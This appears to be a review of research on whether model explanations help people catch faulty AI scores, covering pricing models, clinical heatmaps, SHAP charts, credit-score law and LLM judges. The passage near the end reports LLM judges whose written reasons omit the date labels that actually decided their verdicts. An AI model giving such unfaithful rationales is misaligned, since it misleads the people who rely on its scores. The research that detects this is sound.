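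A pilot study suggests that the timing of the first estimate matters. Participants in the pilot estimated one apartment's price, saw the model's prediction, revised their estimate and moved on to the next apartment. People with the two-input formula soon began to give first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen. The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the formula's prices per bathroom and per square foot. If so, someone who uses a transparent tool every day may no longer have an independent first estimate to compare with its score.

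Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two reasons why visible coefficients hindered participants. The first is information overload, in which people overlooked the strange combination of rooms because there were so many numbers on the screen. The second is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number the person has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants could see their own guess of the model's output while they made their final estimate. Those who knew the formula had guessed accurately, so the number they saw was far too high. Those who did not know it had guessed lower, and seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout.

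The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and used only the two-input model. It included two invented apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the 726-square-foot one and another of 350 square feet. Half the participants saw a red message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take it into account. Without the message, participants who saw the coefficients again corrected the model's prices less. With the message, participants departed further from the model's prices, and showing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference for either apartment.

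The gap remained even when participants made no guess of their own, which is good evidence that anchoring on that guess was not the whole explanation. The support for information overload is weaker. The researchers did not measure what participants had noticed, and the two-input formula contains only three numbers, which is not much information. If overload were the cause, eight coefficients should also do more harm than two. The researchers had found no strong effect of this kind on how well participants corrected mistakes, although the eight-input formula did lead to the worst estimates on ordinary apartments.

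Seeing the arithmetic, such as three bathrooms at $350,000 each, may instead have made people feel that the high price was justified. The message could have undone this effect just as well as it could have relieved overload, especially since it also told people to adjust their estimates. Asking participants afterwards how many bathrooms the apartment had would have helped to tell the two explanations apart.

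Whatever the mechanism, the warning is a practical remedy if the tool can recognise unusual cases. The researchers suggest training a second model to do this. In their experiment, they already knew which apartments were unusual, and the model overpriced every apartment that carried a warning. People might pay less attention to warnings if they were often unnecessary.

The researchers had designed their trick cases by reading the model's coefficients and noticing how much it added to the price for a bathroom. People who looked for the flaw could therefore find it in the formula, but that task is closer to finding why a fault recurs than to pricing one apartment.

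### Highlights that miss the deciding detail

Academic journals and conferences shortlist reviewers using affinity scores, which measure how similar a submitted paper is to a reviewer's own publications. An editor then picks from the list. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) wanted to know what would help editors choose well. Editors are hard to recruit, so the researchers gave 271 people online the similar task of deciding which of three news articles a short summary described. Each article came with an affinity score.

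Twelve of the 16 questions were hard, with three articles on the same topic that differed only in small details. On these, the article with the highest score was the right one only a third of the time, no better than chance, so participants often had to overrule the score. One group saw only the scores. The others also saw highlights in the articles, produced by SHAP, a program that picks out key sentences, or one of two methods the researchers designed for the task. These two methods marked the passages most similar to each sentence of the summary.

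| What participants saw | Correct on hard questions |
|---|---|
| Scores only | 46.6% |
| Scores and SHAP highlights | 35.2% |
| Scores and key sentences | 36.7% |
| Scores and passages matched by meaning | 58.6% |

SHAP highlights lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points, almost to the level of someone who always picked the highest score. The paper's example shows how this could happen. A summary of a volcanic eruption mentioned rising river levels, a detail that only the correct article contained. The SHAP highlights did not make this detail stand out, because they showed which words had moved the affinity score, and that score did not reflect the difference between the articles. Highlighting by meaning did make the detail stand out. People who saw these highlights also took 33 seconds per hard question, compared with 42 for people who saw only the scores.

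In every group shown highlights, most participants said the highlights had helped, even in the groups whose accuracy fell. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe this outcome as greater confidence with worse decisions. "Confidence" here refers to the answers about helpfulness, which is not quite the same as participants being sure they chose the right article.

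The participants were not editors, and people who know their field might have ignored unhelpful highlights. But in another study that Chen and Talwalkar describe, professional fraud analysts judged real online purchases with a model's fraud score. None of three common explanation methods, including SHAP, improved their decisions over the score alone.

### Clinicians and a biased model

A randomised study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023 tested whether medical staff would notice a deliberately biased model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the study, whose first author was the computer scientist Sarah Jabbour. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their test results and chest X-rays, and judged how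 likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

For some patients, they also saw a model's ratings of these likelihoods. The researchers had trained some models to be reasonably accurate and others to be systematically wrong. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw a heatmap of the X-ray areas that had influenced the rating. For the age-biased model, the heatmap highlighted areas outside the lungs that reveal a patient's age, such as low-density bones.

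| Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI | Rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, participants who saw heatmaps were about 2 points more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 3-point loss to a 7-point gain, so heatmaps may have helped a little. Even a 7-point gain would have left participants about 4 points less accurate than they were without AI.

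The clinician had to infer a lot from the heatmap. A coefficient of $350,000 per bathroom at least makes its effect explicit, whereas yellow patches on the collarbones do not make it explicit that the model is reacting to age. The clinician had to know that the colours marked influence, find it strange that bones should matter to pneumonia, and then discount the rating. Jabbour similarly says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

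Later clinical studies also found small effects, though they tested ordinary models rather than deliberately biased ones. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had mattered, but the last gain was not significant. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) reports that clinicians diagnosing genetic syndromes found AI predictions and heatmaps of patients' faces useful, particularly when these agreed with their own reasoning, but the support had little effect on their diagnoses.

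### Sleep experts who could check the signals themselves

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. Eight professionals searched overnight recordings for arousals, brief interruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. An AI calculated a confidence score for each moment of a recording and suggested an arousal wherever the score crossed a threshold. The black-box version displayed only these suggestions, while the explained version also displayed the score, the threshold and the signals that had mattered most, such as pulse or breathing.

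The experts used each form of the assistant either from the start or as a check after scoring a recording by hand. Explanations made little difference when the experts used the assistant from the start. When they used it as a later check, they reached an average of 90% of the AI's own performance with explanations and 69% with the black box, which the researchers report as an improvement of about 30%.

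That figure probably overstates the benefit of the explanations. Each condition used a different patient's recording, and the AI did worse on the recording used for the explained checks, which made its performance easier to come close to. On F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false arousals, the experts averaged 0.59 with explanations and 0.52 without, a difference of about 13%. Because all eight experts reviewed the same patient's recording in each condition, some of this difference may also be due to the patients.

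The correct answers were also uncertain. They came from the clinic whose records had trained the AI, and the experts' unaided annotations agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the experts adopting the clinic's habits through the AI.

Explanations roughly doubled scoring time, from a median of 38 to 66 minutes when the AI was used for later checks and from 18 to 36 minutes when it was used from the start. All eight experts said that the explanations helped them check the AI's suggestions. They rated their trust at 8.8 out of 10 with explanations and 7.3 without them.

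One participant, HU-5, said that the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly. On the two recordings that the experts first scored by hand, it had found 130 of the clinic's 160 arousals and added 80 false ones. After using the AI on these recordings, HU-5 had marked 311 arousals, 178 of them false. Kraft and colleagues call this misplaced trust. HU-5 had also marked 130 false arousals when working alone, so the AI did not cause the whole problem. Because HU-5 used both forms of the assistant, there is no way to tell how much of the trust came from the explanations.

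When participant HU-5 later had the black-box assistant from the start, they looked only at the stretches the AI had marked and accepted nearly all of its suggestions. Their arousal count was the most accurate of the eight in that condition because the AI happened to do well on that recording.

### Whether people read the explanation at all

An explanation can't reveal a fault to someone who doesn't read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) discovered this problem by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*. Online participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. The AI gave a yes-or-no answer instead of a number, but its explanations were feature attributions, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

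To identify careless participants, the researchers included in one explanation a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants shown this explanation, 87% missed the instruction, although they had all passed an ordinary attention test. Across the study, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 44.8% of cases.

The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice and they had little reason to read on. In general, people spent only about half as long on advice that matched their own view. Quick decisions were no less accurate overall, so skimming was a sensible way to get through the task, but it lets faults in expected scores go unnoticed.

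When the AI disagreed with them, participants changed their minds in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of those where it was wrong. Text explanations were especially persuasive for people with no experience of AI, who changed their minds almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). People with AI experience did better with texts, changing their minds in 36.9% of the cases where the AI was wrong and 51.1% of those where it was right, but bar charts misled them in 59% of the cases where it was wrong. The researchers explored these subgroups after seeing the data, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the broad finding that longer explanations persuaded more people without making them much better at spotting errors.

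### When checking costs less than doing the work

Skimming makes sense if a check takes more effort than it is likely to save. Suppose the teacher believes that one score in 20 is wrong, and that catching a wrong one saves her half an hour of dealing with a complaint. On average, a check saves her a minute and a half at most. If each check takes two minutes, she would save time by ignoring the explanations, even though she would miss every faulty score.

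Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of reasoning in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Across five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. The researchers varied how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money was at stake, and all three affected over-reliance. In some conditions, explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice. Mazes suit explanations because checking whether a proposed route runs into a wall takes much less effort than finding a route.

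*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. On this view, explaining how the AI reasoned is not enough, and most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

This argument fits the earlier results. A user who knows that a bathroom adds $350,000 still can't tell what a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is worth. Recent sales of similar apartments would be more useful. Likewise, a heatmap of a chest X-ray can't confirm pneumonia. In the reviewer study, however, the passages matched by meaning let participants quickly check whether an article contained each detail of the summary, and this was the aid that raised accuracy. Sleep experts could also check the AI's reasons against pulse and breathing signals, which they can read.

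Fok and Weld also distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and by the strategy behind it. HU-5 accepted nearly all of the AI's suggestions, which had a good outcome on one recording but was a poor strategy, because HU-5 could not have known how well the AI would do on that patient.

Fok and Weld proposed their theory after the apartment and reviewer studies appeared, so later results test it better. Besides the clinician and sleep studies, several studies from 2026 are relevant. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made claims about a dataset and linked each one to the steps of the analysis behind it. Participants rated incorrect claims as less accurate when they had these links than when they had the program code or no explanation. The code also contained the reasoning, but the links were probably easier to use. However,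 people may doubt a claim and still act on it, so these ratings don't show what participants would decide.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking study, tested explanations that quoted the relevant evidence and described how it supported the AI's verdict. These explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation, whereas earlier fact-checking studies had found that general summaries could mislead people. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some participants said they had spotted the AI's errors by reading its explanations. But participants reported using the explanations slightly less often when the AI was wrong (48.1% of cases) than when it was right (55.5%).

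The same type of explanation can also work in one task and fail in another. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants recovered best from AI errors with a language model's explanations on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. On visual puzzles, they recovered worst with those explanations, although the differences between the aids on the puzzles were not statistically significant. One possible reason is that a reader can check a written argument against the text of an LSAT question line by line, but has to translate it back into shapes to check it against a puzzle.

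Even a user who rightly rejects a score may not know what to put in its place. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people the AI's two most likely answers to hard questions on which it had low confidence. When the AI was wrong, 61% of participants still adopted its suggestion. Those who rejected it found the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

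## Tracing a repeated fault to its cause

A teacher who finds one padded essay that the automated grader scored too high can just lower the grade. If the grader keeps overrating essays, she would do better to find out why by comparing cases, forming a hypothesis about what the overrated ones have in common, and testing it.

Suppose the linear grader, which adds 0.05 points per word, gives several 400-word essays 10 points for length. Because 400 words is the average length, these essays should get 0 points for length whatever the weight, so too high a weight can't be the cause. The user compares the essays and notices that all of these students pasted the 200-word assignment instructions above their own text. The grader may be counting the instructions as part of the essay. To test this, she deletes them from one essay and resubmits it. If she is right, the points for length will drop to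 0, and the total score will fall by 10 unless the instructions also affected another input.

She could not have learned this from any single explanation. The 10 points showed that something was wrong with length, but she needed the other essays to see what.

### After-Action Review for AI

The US Army devised the after-action review, a structured discussion of what happened in an exercise and why. Researchers at Oregon State University adapted it into After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI), a procedure for people who assess an AI system's decisions. It has seven steps:

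1. A facilitator explains the domain, such as the rules of a game.
2. The facilitator explains what the system is trying to achieve.
3. For one decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen.
4. An assessor describes what did happen.
5. The assessor explains why it happened.
6. The assessor writes down what they learned from this decision.
7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for other decisions, the assessor writes down what they learned from all of them.

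In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested the procedure with 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours but had never taken a course on AI. Participants watched an AI agent lose a game based on StarCraft II, in which two players buy troops and send them to attack each other's bases. The game paused at two of the agent's decisions, and participants had 10 to 40 minutes at each to look for faults in its reasoning. The explanation showed five of the moves the agent had considered, what it expected to happen after each, and a score for each move, which was the agent's estimated chance of winning if it made that move.

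The explanations contained ten faults. In one, the agent put its chance of winning at over 99% if it bought one marine and at 0.1% if it bought two. Two such similar moves can't have such different outcomes, though either number might look plausible alone. In another, the agent predicted that its opponent would have two new soldiers of one type in the next round, although the opponent had only one building that could produce them, and it made one per round.

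All 65 participants predicted what the agent would do at each decision and then described what it had done. The 33 people in the AAR/AI group also wrote why they thought it had acted this way and what they would change. They worked through the explanation one row at a time, answered the same questions about every problem they reported, and could give each problem a label. The other 32 participants saw the same explanation but explored it in any order.

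On average, the AAR/AI group found 23.3% of the faults and the other group found 8.0%. The AAR/AI group also reported about twice as many problems, 13.2 per person compared with 6.3, which gave them more chances to find faults by luck. But their reports were also more accurate, with a precision of 17.9% compared with 11.6%. Khanna and colleagues write that AAR/AI users were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault. That figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities. The average share of faults found was about three times as high in the AAR/AI group.

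Even with the procedure, people missed most of the faults, although the researchers had exaggerated some to make them easier to notice. The experiment also tested only part of AAR/AI, because both groups had the same tutorial and made the same predictions. The gain could have come from the additional questions, the fixed order, the labels or the extra time the AAR/AI group took.

Participants whose labels named a concept from the game, an idea about AI or a problem with the arithmetic, such as "battlefield counting issues", found more faults. Labels that only recorded a position, such as "first row", were not associated with finding more faults. A label that names what several problems share is a rough hypothesis about their cause. However, people who were good at finding faults may also have been good at naming them.

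### Why data scientists accepted suspicious charts

The game players knew that the agent would lose and that their job was to find problems, but professionals who build models usually have no such warning. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they explored a model that predicted from 1994 US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP to explain the model. Six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up, so a chart can show each input's effect as a curve.

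The researchers built six common problems into the data and the tasks:

| Problem | What participants faced | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | The average age, 38, replaced the real age of 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two columns held the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three names for federal employees counted as three kinds of job | 1 of 11 |
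| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours came in wide bands | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | A question asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | A task asked for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

Most participants recognised the last two problems, which a data scientist could suspect from experience without studying a chart. Far fewer noticed the four problems in the data. The missing values produced a spike in predicted income at age 38, and the duplicate education column split the importance of education between two columns, so each seemed to matter less than education did.

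The questions directed participants to the right place, for example by asking how age was related to income. The scoring was also lenient, since any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish for more tests counted as noticing the problem. Participants still noticed only 2.5 of the six problems on average, while they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Several participants saw the spike and explained it away. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided it made sense. Another compared average values in the dataset and took the matching result as confirmation. But this comparison used the same corrupted ages as the model, so the result would have matched the chart whether or not the spike was real. Counting how many people in the data were exactly 38 would have been more revealing.

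Others trusted the charts because SHAP and the GAM software were popular and publicly available. One participant did not fully understand SHAP values but assumed that the tool showed them for a reason. Another also did not fully understand them, and so began to doubt that SHAP explained anything.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Some saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly more likely to voice a specific suspicion or consider the model unfit for use. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds rated the model as ready to deploy. Many people seem to have felt vaguely uneasy without forming a hypothesis they could test.

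### Whether the explanation contains the clue at all

When people miss a fault, the explanation may have been too hard to read, or it may have lacked the information they needed. These possibilities are hard to separate in a user study, so Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) replaced the user with a machine learning program in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*.

For the missing-values problem, the researchers trained many income models and corrupted the ages in the training data for some of them. They then gave a program sets of cases with explanations, told it which sets came from models trained on corrupted data, and tested whether it could classify new sets. If the program succeeds, the explanations must contain a clue to the fault. If it does no better than guessing, they probably contain no clue, although a better program might still find one.

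The researchers compared SHAP and GAM explanations with LIME, a method that approximates a model's behaviour around one case with a simple linear formula. They also tested the program with the cases and the model's predictions alone. Finally, they gave the same task to people online, 20 for each type of explanation:

| Explanation | Program, 1 case | Program, 10 cases | Program, 100 cases | Program, 1,000 cases | People, 1,000 cases |
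|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 63.2% | 84.0% | 99.8% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 64.8% | 87.7% | 100% | 100% | 64.4% |
| LIME | 55.2% | 56.9% | 64.5% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Prediction only | 57.5% | 57.4% | 58.2% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

A single SHAP explanation contained little evidence of the corrupted ages, but a hundred together revealed them almost every time. A large contribution from age 38 could be genuine in any one case, and it looks odd only when compared with the contributions for people aged 37 and 39.

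Some faults take fewer cases to recognise. *Simulated User Studies for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Plumb and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of this research, also examined training data in which 1% of the outcomes were wrong. With five SHAP explanations, the program recognised this fault 81.2% of the time in the census data and 99.5% of the time in data on whether a room was occupied. The number of cases a user needs therefore depends on both the fault and the data.

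The simulation correctly predicted that people would do better with SHAP or GAM than with LIME or predictions alone, but not how well they would do. People saw all 1,000 cases summarised in scatter plots, and about a third of their answers were wrong even with SHAP and GAM, which had given the program a perfect score. They had practised on only 15 examples, far fewer than the program used.

The program also had an easier job than the data scientists, because the researchers had in effect told it which fault to look for, and it only had to detect whether that fault was present. It did not have to think of missing values as a possible cause, and it could not be swayed by a tool's popularity or invent a story about why 38-year-olds earn so much. Chen and colleagues therefore propose using simulations to choose which explanations to test on people. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable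 AI* (2022) agrees that simulations can't yet replace user studies, partly because people have cognitive biases.

An explanation that helps users notice a fault may not help them test its cause. To test a hypothesis, a user often has to predict how changing one input would affect the score. When Chen and colleagues asked people whether increasing an input would increase a model's output, those shown SHAP values were right 41.4% of the time, no better than guessing, while those shown LIME explanations were right 69.4% of the time. In this experiment, SHAP values were the most useful explanation for noticing the corrupted ages, and LIME explanations didn't help with that task.

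### Understanding a fault that the tool has marked

Some software searches for faults and shows the user where one probably is. In *Explaining Software Fault Predictions to Spreadsheet Users*, Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues (2023) studied a tool that gives each formula in a spreadsheet a suspiciousness score, such as 80.92%. They recruited 120 experienced spreadsheet users online and gave them a real spreadsheet from the energy company Enron. The tool had already highlighted the three faulty formulas in it. One calculated a total but left out the last row. Participants had to write what was wrong with each formula, and the researchers awarded up to 2 points per answer.

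One group saw only the suspiciousness score. A second saw a bar chart of the three formula features that had contributed most to the score, according to LIME. A third saw the same features described in general sentences, for example that references to cells above or to the left might be missing. The fourth saw explanations written by the researchers that named the exact fault.

| What participants saw | Average points out of 2 |
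|---|---|
| Score only | 1.40 |
| Score and bar chart | 1.12 |
| Score and general sentences | 1.58 |
| Score and explanation of the exact fault | 1.83 |

The last group had a large advantage because their explanations practically contained the answer. The general sentences are a fairer test of what software can do. For the most complicated formula, people who read them gave better answers than people who saw the bar chart, but they didn't do significantly better on any of the three formulas than people who saw only the score. People who saw the bar chart did worse on average than those who saw only the score, and several misread the chart's numbers.

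People who saw the bar chart still reported as much trust in the tool as those who read the sentences, and more than those who saw only the score. A designer who measured only trust would have concluded that the chart worked.

These results don't show that explanations help people find more faults, because the tool had already found the faults and raised no false alarms that an explanation could have helped users reject. The researchers also removed the best opportunity to trace a repeated fault. The original spreadsheet had the same mistake in seven cells of one column, but they corrected six of them to keep the task manageable. Seven matching errors would have suggested that someone had copied a faulty formula down the column.

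### Changing the reasons behind an output

Users who know the cause of a fault may want to remove that cause, but many systems only let them correct individual outputs. If someone moves an email from Bob about hockey into a sports folder, the program may wrongly learn that all of Bob's emails belong there. In explanatory debugging, the program shows the reasons for an output, and the user corrects them directly.

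In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues describe a program they built to sort messages into hockey and baseball. For each message, it shows which words pointed to which topic, how many messages are in each folder and how confident the program is. Users can add words, remove them or drag a bar to make a word count for more, and they can undo any of these changes.

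The program compares how often a word occurs in hockey messages and in baseball messages, and the bars adjust that comparison. If "ice" has occurred twice in each and the two folders contain about the same amount of text, the word is no evidence for either topic. Dragging its hockey bar upwards adds imaginary occurrences to the hockey count. Adding six makes "ice" count as about four times as likely in a hockey message as in a baseball message. Every message that contains the word then shifts towards hockey, so one correction can fix the same mistake in many messages.

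In the experiment, 40 people used this program and 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only sort messages into folders. Both versions started with ten sorted messages, and participants had 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible. Those with explanations then scored 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how the program worked, compared with 10.4 for the others. Their programs were also more accurate, with an average F1 of 0.85 compared with 0.77.

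The advantage in accuracy depended on the program using only a short list of words, which users of the explained version could edit. When the researchers recalculated the results using all the words in the sorted messages, the group without explanations scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. Its members had sorted an average of 182 messages each, compared with 47 in the other group. Correcting the program's reasons seems most useful when it has few examples to learn from, and once it has enough, supplying more examples may be better.

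Users also did not learn everything the program showed them. They understood the role of words well but earned only 1.8 of 8 points on questions about the number of messages in each folder, which also influenced the predictions.

An earlier experiment suggests that people don't necessarily pick up such knowledge through use. In *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), 62 people customised an internet radio service over five days. A researcher, rather than the software, gave half of them an additional 15-minute lesson on how the service chose songs, and that half understood it better at the start and end of the study. Neither group's average understanding changed significantly in between. The participants whose understanding improved most were more likely to get the radio to play what they wanted.

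Explanatory debugging suits tools that serve the user's own preferences, where the user decides what counts as correct. It is less suited to essay grading. Most adults know which words relate to hockey, but few students could judge the weights in an essay grader, and a school would not let them set the weights of their own grades even if they could.

### Wrong data behind a credit score

Borrowers can't change the weights in their credit scores, but they can dispute the data. An applicant may be the only person who knows that a late payment on her file belongs to someone else with the same name. To catch the mistake, she needs to see the data in her file, which a list of how much each factor contributed to her score may not show.

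Suppose each late payment takes 10 points off a credit score and the average borrower has three. An applicant who has never paid late should get −10 × (0 − 3) = +30 points compared with the average. If her file wrongly lists two late payments, she gets −10 × (2 − 3) = +10. An explanation that shows only "+10 for payment history" looks favourable, even though the error lowered her score by 20 points. If it also showed "2 late payments", she would recognise the mistake.

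The EU Court of Justice considered what people may learn about such scores in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She asked for information about the logic of the assessment so that she could understand the basis of the calculation and correct it if necessary, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025).

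The Court ruled under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The judgment, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, requires a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles "actually applied". On that wording, a plausible reason that played no part in the calculation would not be enough. People must also be able to tell which of their personal data the system used, according to a summary from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

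A company can't refuse to explain a credit score just by calling its method a trade secret. It must refer the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025).

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that turns down an application to state its principal reasons. The reasons must be specific, and telling applicants that they failed to reach the required score is not enough. The official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no fixed number of reasons but advises against giving more than four.

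For credit scoring systems, the interpretation also requires that the reasons be factors the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022) quotes this passage. The CFPB pointed out in 2024 that a lender also cannot meet the duty by listing the key factors that lowered the applicant's credit score, because the law requires the reasons for the refusal itself. The Fair Credit Reporting Act has separate notice requirements.

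The US rule would help an applicant who was refused mainly because of a false entry, if the stated reason is specific enough for her to recognise the entry. It might not help the applicant with two false late payments. If the lender chose its reasons by comparing her with the average borrower, her payment history would count in her favour, so the lender would not list it. The EU judgment entitles her to know that the system used her payment history, so she would at least know which part of her file to check.

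## Scores justified in writing by a language model

Suppose the teacher gives a language model the essay that repeats itself for two pages. The model returns a 78 with the comment "The essay develops its argument thoroughly and supports it with examples." If the model scored the essay highly because it is long, the word "thoroughly" presents padding as a strength, and the comment hides a scoring fault that a breakdown showing the points given for length would have revealed.

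### How the model produces a number and a reason

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, based on the text so far. A score is a token like any other. A model that has to rate an essay from 1 to 9 might give a probability of 45% to a 7, 35% to a 6 and 20% to a 5. Software usually reports the likeliest score, 7, although more than half of the probability is on lower ones. The average, weighted by probability, is lower:

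0.45 × 7 + 0.35 × 6 + 0.20 × 5 = 6.25

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested four models as judges on pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. The average of a model's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, agreed with the human choice more often than the most likely score did in 92 of 120 comparisons. A user who sees only "7" can't tell whether the model was nearly certain of that score or almost chose a 6.

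A language model writes each word based on the text before it, so the order of the score and the reason matters. One prompt in *BoRP* (2026) tells a model to think of a reason and then choose a score, but requires it to write the score first. The model then has to write a reason that fits the score it has already given, so the written reason can't have influenced the score.

Developers can have a language model explain each score before giving it. In *Why Machines Misread Pedagogical Quality* (2026), a model rated questions for students on qualities such as openness, and wrote an analysis based on the marking criteria before each rating. The analysis helped little with the original criteria, but once the researchers had made the criteria more precise, it brought the model's openness ratings into 94.5% agreement with human ratings.

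Writing the reason first can also make the model look more certain. In one test by Wang and colleagues, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities was about 0.3 points on the nine-point scale when it wrote its reasoning before scoring, and 0.8 when it scored directly. Once the model has argued for one conclusion, most of the probability moves to the score that fits it. Scores based on averages were more accurate without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases.

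Even a correct reason may not determine the score. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reproduces comments on an answer from a Thai bar exam. One examiner gave it 1 point because the candidate had not cited the decisive provision. GPT-5.4 Pro noted the same omission but gave 5.5. Another examiner thought the provision was implicit and gave 7. A reader can confirm that the citation is missing but can't tell from that how many points to deduct.

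For the same reason, a rationale doesn't show whether the grader is strict. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Averaging repeated scores from one model made them more stable but no more accurate. Separate scores for skills such as evidence and organisation can also mislead, because when a model gives them all in one response, a general impression affects each score. Asking for each score separately halved this effect.

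### Reasons that leave out what changed the verdict

A fluent rationale may not reflect the model's actual reasons for a score. Researchers can test this by changing something that should not affect the judgement. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two texts and give a short reason. They labelled each text, for example dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, and then swapped the labels.

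Across 100 pairs of factual answers, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the newer date. The dates must therefore have decided at least 30 of the pairs, but none of the model's reasons mentioned them. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points when it compared stories, and its reasons never mentioned the dates either. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had already found a preference for texts labelled as new, which the rationales often didn't mention.

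Conversely, Qwen3 mentioned the writers' supposed ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for choosing between factual answers, although swapping the ethnicity labels hardly affected its choices. A user who relied on the reasons would have suspected an ethnic bias that had little effect and missed a different bias that had more.

These are older models that chose between texts instead of scoring them, and they had to state their choice before the reason. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether a different procedure helps. They had five small models compare summaries, some of which they had padded with redundant text. When the models used criteria such as accuracy and completeness, 48% to 70% of their explanations had wording that matched the padding, for instance by treating length as detail. When the models first had to write notes with quotations, and then score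 from those notes without changing them, the range fell to 15% to 26%. The padding also changed fewer verdicts. The researchers classified the wording with software and did not check the results against human readers, so the percentages are rough.

Rationales can still help trace a repeated fault. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), a model gave low scores to interpretations that human raters considered accurate. The reason it gave was often that the interpretation contained information "not explicitly stated". Any one of these explanations might have seemed reasonable, but the repetition suggested that the model was applying too literal a standard. Researchers could test this by rewording an interpretation to stay closer to the original and having the model score it again.

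### Experts reviewing scores for teaching videos

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested what experts do with such scores and rationales. Its system rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy, use of examples and pacing. It runs the same language model in three roles. The first lists the video's content and possible errors, the second uses this list to score accuracy and coverage, and the third plays the intended student and scores the other qualities.

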